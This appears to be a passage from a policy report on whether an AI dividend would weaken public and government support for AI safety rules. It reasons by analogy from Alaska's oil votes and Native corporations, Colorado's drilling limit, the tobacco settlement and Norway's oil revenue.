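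### Two votes on oil taxes

Since 2014 Alaskans have voted twice on how much tax oil companies should pay, and both times they sided with the companies.

The first vote, in August 2014, was on whether to repeal an oil tax cut that the legislature had passed the year before. The old tax took a rapidly growing share of profits as oil prices rose. The new one had a flat rate of 35%, with credits for each barrel produced. Supporters of repeal called the cut a giveaway that did not oblige the companies to invest anything in return. Its defenders said high taxes were driving investment elsewhere, and they could point to output that had fallen from a peak of about two million barrels a day in 1988 to roughly a quarter of that. The repeal failed, with about 52.7% voting against it. Oil companies paid for most of the campaign against repeal, which cost around $15 million, some twenty times what the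 other side raised.

In November 2020, Alaskans voted on a higher tax for the state's largest and most profitable oil fields. It failed by 58% to 42% in the nearly complete count reported in Anchorage Daily News' *Oil tax initiative fails*. Opponents raised $24 million, mainly from ConocoPhillips, ExxonMobil, Hilcorp and BP, while supporters raised a little over $1.5 million. Supporters argued that Alaska was not getting a fair share of its own oil and needed the money to reduce its deficit. Opponents warned that the tax would harm an industry that had already cut thousands of jobs that year, and said the legislature was a better place to settle tax policy.

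Wielechowski, who helped write the measure, told the newspaper that early polls had been close. In his view, voters turned against it after Alaska Native corporations, which Indigenous Alaskans own, sided with the companies. One of these corporations provides drilling services to the oil industry.

Both votes appear to support critics of an AI dividend, since a population that lived partly on oil money refused to make oil companies pay more. But by 2020 the dividend gave people a reason to vote for the tax, because every extra $100 million in revenue would have been enough to raise the dividend by about $160 per person. Most voters rejected the tax anyway. They may have doubted that the legislature would pass the money on, or feared that the companies would drill less. After the defeat, Robin Brena, who had chaired the campaign for the measure, warned Alaskans to be ready for further cuts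 to the dividend and perhaps an income tax.

Defending the dividend and defending the oil industry are separate positions in Alaska, and several of the dividend's strongest defenders have wanted to tax oil more heavily. Wielechowski sued to restore the full payment in 2016 and then worked on the 2020 oil tax measure. Stapp is willing to reconsider the oil production tax.

### Other reasons to side with oil companies

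Alaskans would have reasons to protect the oil industry even if they received no dividend. Goldsmith estimated in 2010 that petroleum directly or indirectly accounted for a third of the state's jobs. Oil revenue also helps Alaska do without an income tax or a statewide sales tax. In the 2025 fiscal year, oil brought in about $1.9 billion for general spending, or roughly $2,600 per resident. If the oil stopped, Alaskans would have to replace that money with other taxes or lose the services it pays for. Either would cost them far more than the small effect the lost oil would have on the Permanent Fund.

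Looking at places that produce oil but pay no dividend is one way to judge how much the dividend adds. The table compares how people voted on taxes and restrictions for extractive industries.

| Vote | Proposal | Share voting against | Resource dividend |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, 2006 | Tax oil production | 55% | No |
| Colorado, 2008 | Raise taxes on oil and gas production | 58% | No |
| Alaska, August 2014 | Repeal an oil tax cut | 53% | Yes |
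| Alaska, November 2014 | Require the legislature's approval for large mines near Bristol Bay | 34% | Yes |
| Colorado, 2018 | Keep new oil and gas wells at least 2,500 feet from homes | 55% | No |
| Alaska, 2018 | Tighten permits for projects that could harm salmon | 62% | Yes |
| Alaska, 2020 | Raise taxes on the largest oil fields | 58% | Yes |

The results on oil taxes are nearly the same in states with and without a dividend. Oil companies paid for large campaigns in California and Colorado, as they did in Alaska, so the industry's money is a better explanation for Alaska's votes than the dividend. Jobs and low taxes probably matter as well. Texas and Wyoming have no income tax and pay no dividend, and their politicians are at least as friendly to oil as Alaska's.

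But four votes on oil taxes cannot rule out a modest effect. The states differ in many ways, and California depends on oil much less than Alaska does. The 2014 repeal would have passed if fewer than 3% of voters had switched sides. An effect as large as the one in the Israeli share experiment could have changed the result.

The votes on mines and salmon are closer to safety restrictions, because they were about preventing harm rather than dividing up money. In 2014 about two-thirds of Alaska's voters chose to make it harder to open a large mine near Bristol Bay, where a company wanted to dig for copper and gold upstream of the world's largest wild sockeye salmon run. Part of the royalties from a mine on state land would have gone into the Permanent Fund. The voters acted as Hammond had hoped owners would, and the proposed mine was in the area where he had first tried out his idea.

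Four years later, voters rejected stricter permits for projects that might damage salmon habitat anywhere in the state. The mining measure that passed had threatened only one unbuilt project, which employed few people. The salmon measure worried oil companies, existing mines, builders and unions, and its opponents spent several times as much as its supporters. The dividend can hardly explain the different results, because it went to the same people in both years. The number of jobs at risk and the size of the opposing campaign explain them better.

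### Whether the dividend brings people to the polls

A dividend could also strengthen its constituency by getting more recipients to vote. Hammond wanted to pay only people who had voted in the previous general election, but later learned that the courts would not allow it. Since 2017, Alaska has instead registered eligible people to vote when they apply for the dividend.

Studies disagree about whether the payment itself raises turnout. Loeffler, who treats the dividend as a small basic income, found that it did. Alexander James, Nathaly Rivera and Brock Smith used changes in the size of the payment, which usually arrives about a month before election day. They found that a 10% larger payment raised turnout in elections for governor by 1.4 percentage points, mostly among young and poor people. But a 2019 conference paper found that recipients were 10 to 20 points less likely to vote.

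These findings partly answer different questions. James, Rivera and Smith study what happens when an existing cheque gets bigger, while the 2019 paper tests whether people who get a cheque vote more than people who don't. A dividend could make people less interested in politics in general, and an unusually large one could still revive their interest.

However, the full size of the 2019 result is hard to believe. Around 69% of eligible Alaskans voted in 2020, slightly above the national average. If the dividend had lowered turnout by 10 to 20 points, Alaska would have reached 79% to 89% without it, matching or beating the highest turnout of any state that year.

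It is also hard to compare recipients fairly with non-recipients. About 95% of Alaskans get the dividend, according to Goldsmith, and the rest include new arrivals and prisoners, who would vote less for other reasons. Comparing Alaskans with people in other states avoids that problem, but Alaska introduced its dividend during an oil boom and within two years of abolishing its income tax, so it would be hard to separate the effects of the three.

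The estimate by James, Rivera and Smith comes from a better design, since the state does not choose the size of the fund's returns to suit an election. But everyone gets the same amount in a given year, and Alaska held only about ten elections for governor between 1982 and 2018, so a few unusual campaigns could strongly influence the result. Because politicians have set the amount themselves since 2016, a large payment may now also coincide with a fight over the dividend that would bring people out to vote anyway.

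The study's estimate also seems too large to apply to big changes. If it held for changes of any size, doubling the dividend would raise turnout by about ten points. The 2022 payment was about twice that of 2018, yet fewer Alaskans voted. Turnout fell in most of the country that year, so one election does not refute the study, but it is a reason for caution. A larger cheque before an election probably brings some extra people to the polls, but none of these studies shows that they vote for the oil industry.

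### A safety shutdown at Prudhoe Bay

Alaska has come closest to a safety pause in 2006. After a large spill that March at Prudhoe Bay, the state's biggest oil field, federal regulators ordered BP to inspect its pipelines. The inspections found severe corrosion, and in August BP shut down about half of the field's production. The state lost royalties and taxes while the oil stayed in the ground.

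Alaskans mostly blamed BP, which had neglected its pipes, rather than the regulators. The state later sued the company for the lost revenue, and BP paid about $255 million. Alaskans reacted as owners angry at the company managing their property, much as Hammond's idea of ownership would suggest. The harm was also visible, and once BP had found the corrosion, hardly anyone could argue that the pipes were safe. People who disagree about whether an AI model is dangerous would have no comparable physical evidence to examine.

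The shutdown did not threaten the dividend either. That October's cheque rose to $1,107, from $846 the year before, because it depended on several years of investment earnings from around the world. A fund that held only AI companies would probably lose value as soon as regulators stopped those companies' work. Alaskans have never had to choose between a safety rule and a visibly smaller cheque, so we can't tell from their record which they would defend.

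## Communities that own shares in oil, mining and logging

Alaska's statewide dividend comes from investments all over the world, so a limit on drilling barely affects it. A limit on AI would affect payments from a fund of AI shares much more. Two groups of Americans already have an income tied more closely to an activity that a restriction might stop: Native Alaskans with shares in regional corporations, and people who own the oil and gas under a piece of land.

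### How Native Alaskans became shareholders

After oil companies found the Prudhoe Bay field in 1968, unsettled Native land claims stood in the way of a pipeline across Alaska. The Alaska Native Claims Settlement Act of 1971 ended those claims in exchange for 44 million acres and nearly $1 billion. Instead of creating reservations, Congress gave the land and money to twelve for-profit regional corporations and more than 200 village corporations, as Schutt (2016) explains in *ANCSA Section 7(i)*. Native people born by 18 December 1971 could enrol as shareholders, and most received 100 shares in their regional corporation. Shareholders cannot sell their shares, according to Alaska Business' *Sharing Value*, so they gain only through dividends and other benefits, such as scholarships. Citizens would be in much the same position with a public AI fund.

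Because some regions had oil or timber and others had neither, Section 7(i) of the act makes each regional corporation share 70% of its net income from timber and minerals on its settlement land. The twelve corporations divide that money according to how many people originally enrolled in each. They then pass half of what they receive to village corporations and to shareholders who don't belong to one, as Koniag's *ANCSA 7(i) Explained* describes.

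Arctic Slope Regional Corporation enrolled about 5% of the original shareholders. If it earns $100 from oil under its land, it keeps $30 and shares $70, of which it gets back $3.50. The other $66.50 goes to the rest of Native Alaska, so almost every Native shareholder has a small stake in Arctic oil. The sharing rule does not cover services such as drilling and construction, so a corporation keeps everything it earns by working for oil companies.

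Three of the corporations have taken very different positions on extraction.

| | Arctic Slope | Bristol Bay | Sealaska |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | Oil drilling | Pebble copper and gold mine | Logging |
| Position | Supports it | Opposes it | Ended its own |
| Owner of the resource | Partly the corporation | The state | The corporation |
| Effect on its dividend if the activity stops | Possibly large | Little or none | None expected |

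### Arctic Slope and the oil fields

Arctic Slope belongs to the Iñupiat of Alaska's northern coast. In 2024 it paid $188.3 million in dividends to more than 14,000 shareholders, or about $13,000 each, according to the Alaska State Legislature's *House Resources Standing Committee* (2025). The corporation also refines fuel, builds roads and schools, and works for the federal government. The settlement act exempts Native corporations from most federal securities law, and GAO, the auditing office of Congress, found that oversight of their financial reports is limited, so outsiders can't easily tell how much of the dividend depends on oil.

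The local government depends on oil even more clearly. KNBA (2019) reported that the industry paid the North Slope Borough about $370 million a year in property taxes, or more than $30,000 for each of its roughly 11,000 residents. In Kaktovik, a village of about 250 people, oil money helped build a $16 million basketball gym and pays for a full-time fire department. The village's residents have flush toilets, which dozens of other Alaskan villages lack.

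Kaktovik is the only village inside the Arctic National Wildlife Refuge, where Congress legalised drilling in 2017. Lampe, the president of its village corporation, told Congress that the corporation owns about 92,000 acres of the surface. Arctic Slope Regional Corporation owns the minerals underneath. In a letter, the Iñupiat Community of the Arctic Slope, North Slope Borough and Arctic Slope Regional Corporation (2025) supported more leasing in the refuge and in the National Petroleum Reserve to its west. They said restrictions had made it harder to provide for their communities and pay for essential services.

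The refuge has produced no oil, and it may never produce much. Bohrer (2026) reported in *Limited interest in latest oil and gas lease sale* that a lease sale in June 2026 raised only $3.7 million. The winners were a state corporation and one small company. An industry observer told Early (2026), in *ANWR lease sale draws $3.7M in winning bids*, that the firms with the billions of dollars needed to develop the area did not bid. For now, a drilling ban in the refuge would deprive shareholders of possible future income, while a ban at Prudhoe Bay would eliminate most of the borough's budget.

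Arctic Slope also backed Willow, a large ConocoPhillips oil project that the Biden administration approved in 2023 on federal land in the petroleum reserve. The corporation would own none of the oil but could earn money from services, and the borough could tax the equipment. Rosemary Ahtuangaruak, then mayor of Nuiqsut, the nearest village, opposed the project because she feared for residents' health and the caribou they hunt. Yet many people in Nuiqsut had something to gain, because they hold shares in Arctic Slope and in a village corporation that earns money from oil.

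The region's leaders have opposed drilling when it threatened hunting and brought in little money. In 2007 the North Slope Borough and Iñupiat whalers went to court to stop Shell from exploring in the Beaufort Sea, where they hunt bowhead whales. The wells would have been in federal waters, where the borough could not collect property tax. In 2014 Arctic Slope and six village corporations made a deal for a possible share in Shell's leases in the neighbouring Chukchi Sea, and Arctic Slope supported the drilling there. Shell abandoned the drilling a year later. The stake may have won Arctic Slope over, but Shell had also agreed to work around the whaling season, and Arctic Slope is a separate body from the borough that sued.

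### Kaktovik and the Gwich'in

Even in Kaktovik, oil money has not produced agreement. Scruggs (2019), in *How the prospect of oil drilling in Alaska’s Arctic refuge is dividing*, described the village as almost evenly split over drilling. Robert Thompson, who guides tourists to see polar bears, told him that fossil fuels were melting the bears' habitat. The mayor, Nathan Gordon Jr., supports drilling and thinks caribou can live alongside it.

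The Gwich'in, who live south of the refuge, are its best-known defenders. According to LAist's *As oil drilling nears in Arctic Refuge*, Arctic Village has about 150 people and relies on the Porcupine caribou herd, which often gives birth on the refuge's coastal plain. The village's first chief told a hearing that he lived off the animals, according to the Bureau of Land Management's *Arctic Village Public Meeting Transcript* (2018). In the 1970s, Arctic Village and its neighbour Venetie chose to keep their former reservation land instead of taking shares in a regional corporation. Drilling would therefore put their food at risk without paying them a dividend.

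The Gwich'in oppose drilling on the calving ground, but in 1984 they offered oil companies leases on nearly 2 million acres of their own land. Nobody found any oil. Radio Canada International's *In debate over Alaska drilling, two Indigenous representatives clash* (2017) recounts this, partly from a leaflet in which a pro-drilling group treats the offer as hypocrisy. The leases would have paid the Gwich'in and would not have touched the calving ground, so either the money or the smaller harm could explain the difference.

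The two communities also disagree about how much drilling would harm the herd. The Gwich'in expect irreversible damage, while Kaktovik's mayor expects little. People may find it easier to doubt a harm when they are paid for the activity that might cause it. But Kaktovik's residents have lived near oil fields for decades and have seen caribou around them, so their view could come from experience.

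### Bristol Bay and the Pebble mine

Bristol Bay Native Corporation has opposed the Pebble mine since 2009 because of the danger to salmon. The corporation's *BBNC Shareholders Voice Strong Opposition to Pebble Mine in Recent Survey* (2019) reports that 76% of responding shareholders opposed the mine and 15% supported it. Among respondents living in the region, 83% opposed it and 11% supported it. The margin is too large to dismiss, even though the corporation ran the survey itself and fewer than half of its shareholders replied.

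Opposing the mine cost the shareholders little. The corporation would have earned no royalty from the ore, which lies under state land, and its dividend comes from other businesses. But in June 2020 the mine's developer promised local adults a dividend totaling at least $3 million a year, starting before the mine produced any ore (Alaska Public Media, *Developers of proposed Pebble Mine offer dividends to everyone in Bristol Bay*, 2020). If 3,000 people registered, each would get $1,000 a year, and more once the mine made money. According to Saving Seafood (2020), the long-term payment would be 3% of the mine's net profit.

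The offer is unusually close to what critics fear from AI companies, and the payment was almost the same size as the Sanders dividend. It did not win over the corporation, which called it a "pay-off programme", according to Mining Journal's *Pebble offers revenue sharing*. In an earlier poll, described in NRDC's *Poll Finds Overwhelming Local Opposition to the Pebble Mine*, 70% of the residents surveyed saw the developer's talk of revenue sharing as an attempt to buy support. NRDC is an environmental group that opposed the mine. No poll tracked opinion before and after the 2020 offer, so it may still have had a small effect.

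Two village corporations with land near the mine condemned the regional corporation's 2009 decision as a threat to their survival, according to *Alaska Native corporation votes against big mine*. Jobs are scarce in those villages, and a mine would have brought some. But eight other village corporations joined a lawsuit against exploration permits. One of the two critics, Pedro Bay Corporation, changed course in 2021, when its shareholders voted to sell conservation rights over land that the mine needed for a road. The deal was worth about $20 million and allowed them to earn money by keeping the land undeveloped.

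The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) vetoed the mine in 2023. On 1 December 2026, Judge Sharon Gleason upheld most of that decision (Alaska Beacon, *Federal judge upholds EPA’s extraordinary ban of Pebble Mine in Alaska*, 2026). She accepted that the mine would permanently destroy 8.5 miles of salmon streams and alter 29 more.

Bristol Bay Native Corporation declined to back a statewide measure to protect salmon, according to Alaska Public Media's *Bristol Bay Native Corp. against Stand for Salmon initiative* (2017). The measure, which voters rejected in 2018, could have slowed projects all over Alaska, including some that the corporation or its customers might want to build. The corporation owns companies that service North Slope oil fields. Owners can evidently oppose one dangerous project while defending the wider industry, much as an AI shareholder might accept a ban on one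 model but resist a pause in development.

### Sealaska's exit from logging

Sealaska, the regional corporation for southeast Alaska, stopped logging in 2021 after more than forty years. Not long before, it had urged the Trump administration to open more of the region's national forest to loggers, E&E News' *‘It’s going to hurt everybody’* reported. Sealaska's chief executive, Anthony Mallott, said logging had created value for decades, but the corporation could now do well from activities with more lasting benefits. It had bought and built seafood and other ocean businesses over the previous six years, according to Sealaska's *Shift to new businesses aligns with Alaska Native heritage* (2021).

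Sealaska gave up little by this decision. It expected no effect on profits or dividends, Associated Press (2021) reported. It had to share 70% of its net timber income with other regions, so it had less to gain from logging than its ownership of the forest suggests. It could also sell carbon credits, which pay landowners to leave trees standing. In 2018 it committed to keep thousands of acres of old trees uncut for over 100 years, according to Alaska Public Media's *Sealaska Corporation announces multimillion dollar deal to keep trees in the ground* (2018). National Geographic puts Sealaska's income from credits since 2015 at $100 million.

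Sealaska's shareholders had disagreed about logging for years. Some objected to large clear-cuts near their villages, while others had jobs in the woods. By the end few such jobs remained, since timber employed only 1% of the region's workforce, according to Sierra Club's *New Protections for Ancient Trees*. Shareholders also kept receiving money from mines and oil fields in other regions. Sealaska's case shows that owners will leave an industry once it pays them little and they have other income to replace it, but it is much weaker evidence that they would accept an outside ban on a profitable business.

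### Royalty owners and Colorado's drilling limit

In most countries the government owns all underground minerals, but many Americans own the oil and gas beneath land and receive a royalty when a company pumps it. In 2018 Colorado voted on Proposition 112, which would have kept new wells at least 2,500 feet from homes, schools and streams, up from 500 feet for most homes. State regulators estimated that the measure would close 85% of nonfederal land to new surface drilling, and the head of the industry's association called it a ban, according to The Colorado Sun.

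The campaign was mostly about the economy. The Journal reported that a study by business groups predicted up to 147,800 fewer jobs by 2030 and up to $1.1 billion in lost tax revenue, and that supporters of the measure called these figures exaggerated. Opponents, funded almost entirely by oil and gas companies, spent more than $36 million, nearly 43 times as much as supporters, according to Pipeline & Gas Journal (2018). An association of royalty owners joined them, arguing that the measure would take away people's property.

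The measure failed, with 55% voting against it. Three-quarters of voters opposed it in Weld County, the centre of the state's drilling, while more than 70% supported it in Boulder and two other Democratic counties, according to OK Energy Today's *Colorado’s oil and gas counties helped defeat Proposition 112* (2018). Pipeline & Gas Journal reports that the measure would have affected over 600,000 mineral owners. Nearly 2.5 million people voted, so the result would have flipped if about 125,000 had switched sides. That is only a fifth of the mineral owners, but many owners live outside Colorado, and others would have voted no anyway.

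*Partisanship and Proximity Predict Opposition to Fracking in Colorado* (Raimi, Krupnick and Bazilian, 2020) compares precinct votes. Each additional well per square mile was associated with about 0.7% less support for the limit, or 0.2% less after accounting for the precinct's vote for governor. Support was higher where drilling had grown fastest since 2000, perhaps because many residents had moved there for the scenery. The study doesn't separate royalty owners from their neighbours, so people near wells might have voted no because of royalties, jobs, local taxes or long familiarity with drilling.

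Studies of landowners better isolate the effect of the payment itself. Collins and Nkansah's *Divided Rights, Expanded Conflict* surveyed people in West Virginia with gas wells on their land. Those who did not own the minerals reported more problems than those who did. The comparison is useful because earlier owners often sold the mineral rights long ago, so the current owner's opinion of drilling did not decide who got the royalties. But mineral owners can also negotiate where a well goes, and may have fewer problems for that reason. The study did not measure how landowners voted.

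Royalties do not always make people grateful. Interviewers spoke with more than 100 people in Colorado and Pennsylvania and wrote in The Conversation's *Coloradans reject restrictions on drilling distances from homes and schools* that most felt exploited in their dealings with drilling companies, even though they had made money. The Washington Examiner's *Royalty owners see fracking up close and like what they see*, an industry-friendly article, cites a survey in which 71% were satisfied or neutral about operations on their land. That survey covered members of websites for royalty owners, and it would have been more informative if it had counted neutral people separately.

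Colorado's voters did not show much concern for mineral owners as such. On the same day, they rejected Amendment 74, which would have paid owners whenever a law reduced the value of their property. It won 46% of the vote and needed 55%, according to Ballotpedia's *Colorado Amendment 74*. The industry and its royalty owners had defeated a strict drilling limit at the ballot box, but a somewhat weaker one followed two years later. In 2019 the legislature told regulators to put health and safety first, and in 2020 the regulators adopted a 2,000-foot setback, with exceptions.

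### When owners accept a restriction

Bristol Bay provides little evidence about which of the owners' motives matters most, because none of those motives favored the mine. The mine threatened local salmon and fishing jobs, and the corporation's dividend did not depend on it. The North Slope is more informative, since oil brings its people large sums but also puts their hunting at risk. Its leaders have mostly supported oil development, except where it threatened whales.

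The size of the payment relative to other income seems to matter a lot. Pebble's $1,000 had little visible effect, while Arctic Slope's dividend and the borough's taxes support a way of life. An early AI dividend would be closer to Pebble's offer, but in a heavily automated economy it would be closer to Arctic Slope's $13,000, which is within the range of $5,600 to $22,500 calculated earlier for half of the AI surplus. Critics of AI dividends therefore have more reason to worry about payments in the distant future than about the first ones.

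Owners are also more willing to allow an activity when someone else suffers the harm. According to Western Livestock Journal's *Landlords more likely to lease oil/gas*, landlords who did not farm their own land were 21 percentage points more likely to lease their oil and gas rights than owners who did. A global catastrophe caused by AI would harm every dividend recipient, wherever they lived, which should make recipients more willing to accept safety rules than the average royalty owner is.

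But recipients would first have to believe in the danger. The EPA could count the miles of stream that Pebble would destroy, whereas experts disagree widely about the chance of an AI catastrophe. The caribou dispute suggests that people who receive AI money might come to think the technology is safe while those who lose work to it might come to think it is dangerous, with no way to settle the argument before an accident.

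Bristol Bay's fishermen made their living from fishing long before anyone planned the Pebble mine. In Trustees for Alaska's *Court upholds hard-won victory against Pebble mine* (2026), Melanie Brown, a fourth-generation fisherman, said the mine threatened her economic security and her family's health and food. Some workers are already defending their livelihoods against AI in a similar way. Hollywood's writers went on strike for 148 days in 2023, partly over studios' use of AI, and won limits on it. If AI later replaces most such workers, they will no longer have jobs to protect, and the dividend will make up more of their income. Both changes would weaken support for restrictions, so a country that wants strict rules would find it easier to adopt them early.

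Owners who control a company may not need a law to restrain it. Sealaska's board could end logging when it suited the corporation, which had by then found other income. Bristol Bay's shareholders had no say over Pebble and had to rely on regulators and courts. The Sanders plan would give the public half of the votes in AI companies, enough to slow a company down from within. But even with half the votes, a fund could not do what Sealaska did unless it could move its money out of AI.

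Owners' support for a rule can depend as much on who makes it as on what it costs them. When the federal government withdrew protections for parts of the petroleum reserve in 2025, Nagruk Harcharek, who leads a group of North Slope Iñupiat organisations, welcomed the change. Petroleum News quoted him as complaining that officials had adopted the protections without enough consultation with the region's elected leaders. Owners may resist even a rule that costs them little if they feel outsiders have imposed it, which is a reason to give dividend recipients a say in AI restrictions before their payments depend on the outcome.

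## Governments that depend on an industry's revenue

Fiscal dependence, a government's reliance on one industry for a large part of its revenue, gives officials their own reason to oppose safety restrictions on that industry, even if no dividend recipient complains. Legislators commit the revenue to salaries, pensions or tax cuts that they can't easily reverse. If a restriction then shrinks the industry, the finance ministry has to close the resulting deficit with new taxes, spending cuts or borrowing.

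The percentage of its revenue that a government loses is the industry's share of that revenue times the percentage fall in what the industry pays. The Sanders fund would send the Treasury about $350 billion a year. The federal government already collects a little over $5 trillion, so AI would supply about 6% of total revenue, and a 10% fall in the fund's payments would cost $35 billion, or 0.6% of the total. The federal government borrowed about fifty times that $35 billion in 2025 and could easily borrow a little more. Most American states couldn't, because they have to balance their budgets.

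The federal government could later become much more dependent on AI revenue. In the most extreme version of Wossnig's automated economy, half of the AI surplus would be about $7.7 trillion a year at today's level of output, more than the federal government now collects in total. A 10% fall would then reduce revenue by $770 billion a year.

### The rentier state and the "intelligence curse"

In 1970, the economist Hossein Mahdavy described Iran as a "rentier state", a country that regularly receives large rents from abroad. Iran's government got its oil money from foreign companies, so it could spend heavily without taxing its people much. Later writers concluded that a government that doesn't need taxes doesn't need to bargain with taxpayers.

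Michael Ross's "Does Oil Hinder Democracy?" (2001) used data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 and found that oil exporters tended to be less democratic than otherwise similar countries. Ross found some support for three explanations: low taxes and generous spending may weaken the demand for accountability, oil money can pay for soldiers and police, and growth based on oil may not bring the education and skilled work that often precede democracy.

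Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that such comparisons confuse the effects of oil with those of other differences between countries. They followed each country over time, in some cases back to the nineteenth century, and found no sign that growing reliance on oil made governments more authoritarian. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the harm appears only after the 1970s, when many governments took over their oil fields from foreign companies and began to keep most of the profit.

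If Andersen and Ross are right, the danger comes more from the state capturing the rent than from the industry itself, which would be an argument against public ownership of AI. But many of the governments that took over oil fields were already autocratic, and Norway founded a state oil company in 1972 and stayed a democracy. The evidence that oil keeps autocrats in power is stronger than the evidence that it turns democracies into autocracies.

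In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) apply the theory to AI. They argue that once AI does most of the work, governments and companies will earn their money from it and lose their reason to invest in people. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) make a similar argument in *Position*, but they overstate poverty in oil states. They write that most citizens of countries such as Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, but both governments spend a lot on their citizens while giving them little say. That combination may be a better guide to a future with large AI dividends, in which recipients could be comfortable and still have no way to make their government pause a dangerous project.

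Irwin and colleagues want governments to tax AI tokens before they lose interest in their citizens. The tax, like the one Bores proposed, would raise less revenue whenever a rule reduced AI use.

Rentier-state theory is mainly about how much a government needs its citizens, which is a separate question from whether it protects the industry that funds it. A government could depend heavily on AI revenue and still have to face voters, about 80% of whom, in Verasight's survey, would let it block the release of a risky system. The theory gives more reason to worry about safety rules mostly in a distant future, when a government might need AI companies more and voters less. Tobacco and Norwegian oil provide evidence about how democracies treat such industries while they still need voters.

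### The American states and tobacco money

In November 1998, 46 American states settled their lawsuits against the largest tobacco companies over the cost of treating sick smokers. The companies agreed to pay the states every year, with no end date. The Washington State Attorney General gives an estimated total of $206 billion through 2025. The payments depend on national cigarette sales. If sales are 10% below their 1997 level, the annual payment is 9.8% lower than it would otherwise be. The payment also rises each year by 3% or the rate of inflation, whichever is higher.

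The settlement punished tobacco companies for the harm of smoking and gave the states an income from smoking. Many states and counties then sold bonds against their future payments to get cash at once. By 2014, about $36 billion of these bonds were outstanding, according to ProPublica. A state that has sold its payments has passed most of the risk of falling cigarette sales to investors, so it has less financial reason to care how many people smoke, unless it has promised to cover any shortfall.

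The states' dependence on tobacco settlement payments showed in 2003. That March, an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris to pay $10.1 billion for misleading smokers about the safety of "light" cigarettes. To appeal, the company had to post a $12 billion bond guaranteeing payment if it lost. Philip Morris told the states that it might be unable to make its next settlement payment, about $2.6 billion due on 15 April. In *Philip Morris Threatens to Cut Off State Settlement Payments*, Myers (2003), the head of an anti-smoking group, treated this as a threat meant to win the company special protection.

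Attorneys general from 37 states asked Judge Byron to lower the company's bond, according to the Los Angeles Times' *37 Attorneys General Back Philip Morris*. Oklahoma's attorney general asked the court to consider "the fiscal problems of sister states", the Southeast Missourian reported. Byron halved the bond the day before the payment was due. He restored the original amount in August, and the Illinois Supreme Court then set it at $6.8 billion, according to KFF Health News' *Philip Morris Appeals $10.1B Illinois Verdict in State Supreme Court*. The Supreme Court threw out the verdict in 2005.

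The $2.6 billion payment was only about half a percent of the states' general fund spending that year. Even slight dependence on revenue seems to be enough to make officials act when the money is due within days, budgets are already short, as they were after the 2001 recession, and a legal brief costs almost nothing. But the size of a state's potential loss doesn't explain whether it signed the brief. California stood to lose the most, $330.7 million, and appears not to have joined, according to California Healthline's *States File Brief To Lower Philip Morris’ Appeals Bond in Illinois Decision*.

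The attorneys general were protecting Philip Morris's ability to pay. They didn't defend its cigarettes or ask the court to overturn the verdict, and they said they would sue the company if it missed the payment. Their brief also asked for a bond large enough to protect Illinois consumers.

Some legislatures went further and changed the law. Florida, which had its own settlement with the industry, capped appeal bonds at $100 million while a lawsuit by smokers was still in court. When the smokers won $145 billion, Philip Morris and R.J. Reynolds each posted $100 million and appealed within a day, according to California Healthline's *Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds File Bond Appeals*. A writer at FindLaw estimated that about eight states had such caps by the time of the Illinois verdict. Dozens adopted them later. If victims of an AI accident won a judgment that could bankrupt the developer,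 a government that relied partly on the developer's payments would have the same reason to protect it. An AI dividend might therefore weaken companies' liability for harm before it weakened any safety rule.

### Why smoking kept falling

Smoking still declined despite all this. Manufacturers sold about 459 billion cigarettes in the United States in 1998 and 174 billion in 2022, by the Federal Trade Commission's count. The share of adults who smoke fell by more than half, to under 12%. Most states raised their cigarette taxes, many repeatedly. New York State passed a ban on smoking in bars and restaurants in the same month as the Illinois verdict, and in 2022 Californians voted to keep their state's ban on most flavoured tobacco.

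Congress also tightened the rules, giving the Food and Drug Administration power to regulate tobacco in 2009 and raising the minimum age for buying it to 21 in 2019. But Congress receives no settlement money, so its actions don't show how a government that depends on that money behaves.

The payment formula helps explain why the states behaved as they did. Suppose a state has 2% of the country's smokers and gets 2% of the settlement money. If it halves smoking in the state, national sales fall by 1% and so does its payment. The state keeps all its health care savings, while the other states bear nearly all of the lost settlement income. Mancur Olson's collective action problem favours restriction here, because no single state gains much by protecting national cigarette sales.

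The rule that raises payments by at least 3% a year also offset much of the fall in sales. Over 23 years, it roughly doubled the payment for a given level of sales. Treasuries still received much less than they would have if people had kept smoking, but their yearly payments did not fall by 60%.

A national AI fund would spread losses in the same way if a single state passed a strict law. California has nearly 12% of the country's people. If a Californian rule reduced the Sanders fund's payout by $35 billion, Californians would lose about $4 billion and other Americans about $31 billion. The rule would be fairly cheap for Californians, but other Americans would have a reason to ask Congress to override it. If Congress imposed a national pause, Americans would bear the whole cost.

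### Norway's oil and its electric cars

Sanders and Schneier write that the Norwegian government's fiscal reliance on oil companies "has inhibited them from taking climate action". The blog post *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success* is hostile to OpenAI's offer but expresses doubt that such dependence always prevents regulation.

Norway's government depends on oil much more than American states ever depended on tobacco. It taxes oil companies' profits at 78%, owns part of many fields directly and holds two-thirds of the oil company Equinor. Petroleum supplied roughly two-fifths of the state's revenue in 2022, when the war in Ukraine drove up gas prices, and perhaps a tenth in 2020, when prices collapsed.

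Norway protects its budget from these swings by putting its petroleum revenue into a wealth fund that invests abroad. The government can spend about 3% of the fund's value each year. If it gave up an oil field that would have earned the state $10 billion, the budget would eventually lose about $300 million a year. A limit on drilling would therefore create a much smaller deficit than petroleum's share of revenue suggests.

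Yet Norway keeps looking for oil. It awarded 62 new production licences in January 2024 and 53 a year later. Its policy is to "not dismantle but develop" the industry, and it still issues licences in the Arctic, according to Prospect. When oil prices collapsed in 2020, parliament gave oil companies temporary tax relief to keep them investing. Norway's carefully designed fund evidently did not end the government's support for drilling. Officials may care about the size of the fund as well as next year's budget, and they have other reasons to support the industry, including jobs. About 200,000 of Norway's 5.6 million people work in petroleum or for its suppliers.

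Norway exempted electric cars from the heavy taxes on other new cars, and in 2025 about 96% of the new cars sold there were fully electric. This success is weak evidence against Sanders and Schneier, because Norway exports nearly all of its oil, so the policy never threatened the revenue on which the government depends most. When a driver in Oslo gives up petrol, the state loses fuel tax and car tax, but the oil is still sold abroad at the world price.

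Britain is a better test because its restriction on car sales reduces its own tax revenue. The government collects about £24 billion a year in fuel duty, and every driver who switches to an electric car reduces that sum. It still requires manufacturers to sell a rising share of zero-emission cars. To make up for the lost revenue, it plans to charge electric cars 3p a mile from 2028 rather than drop the requirement.

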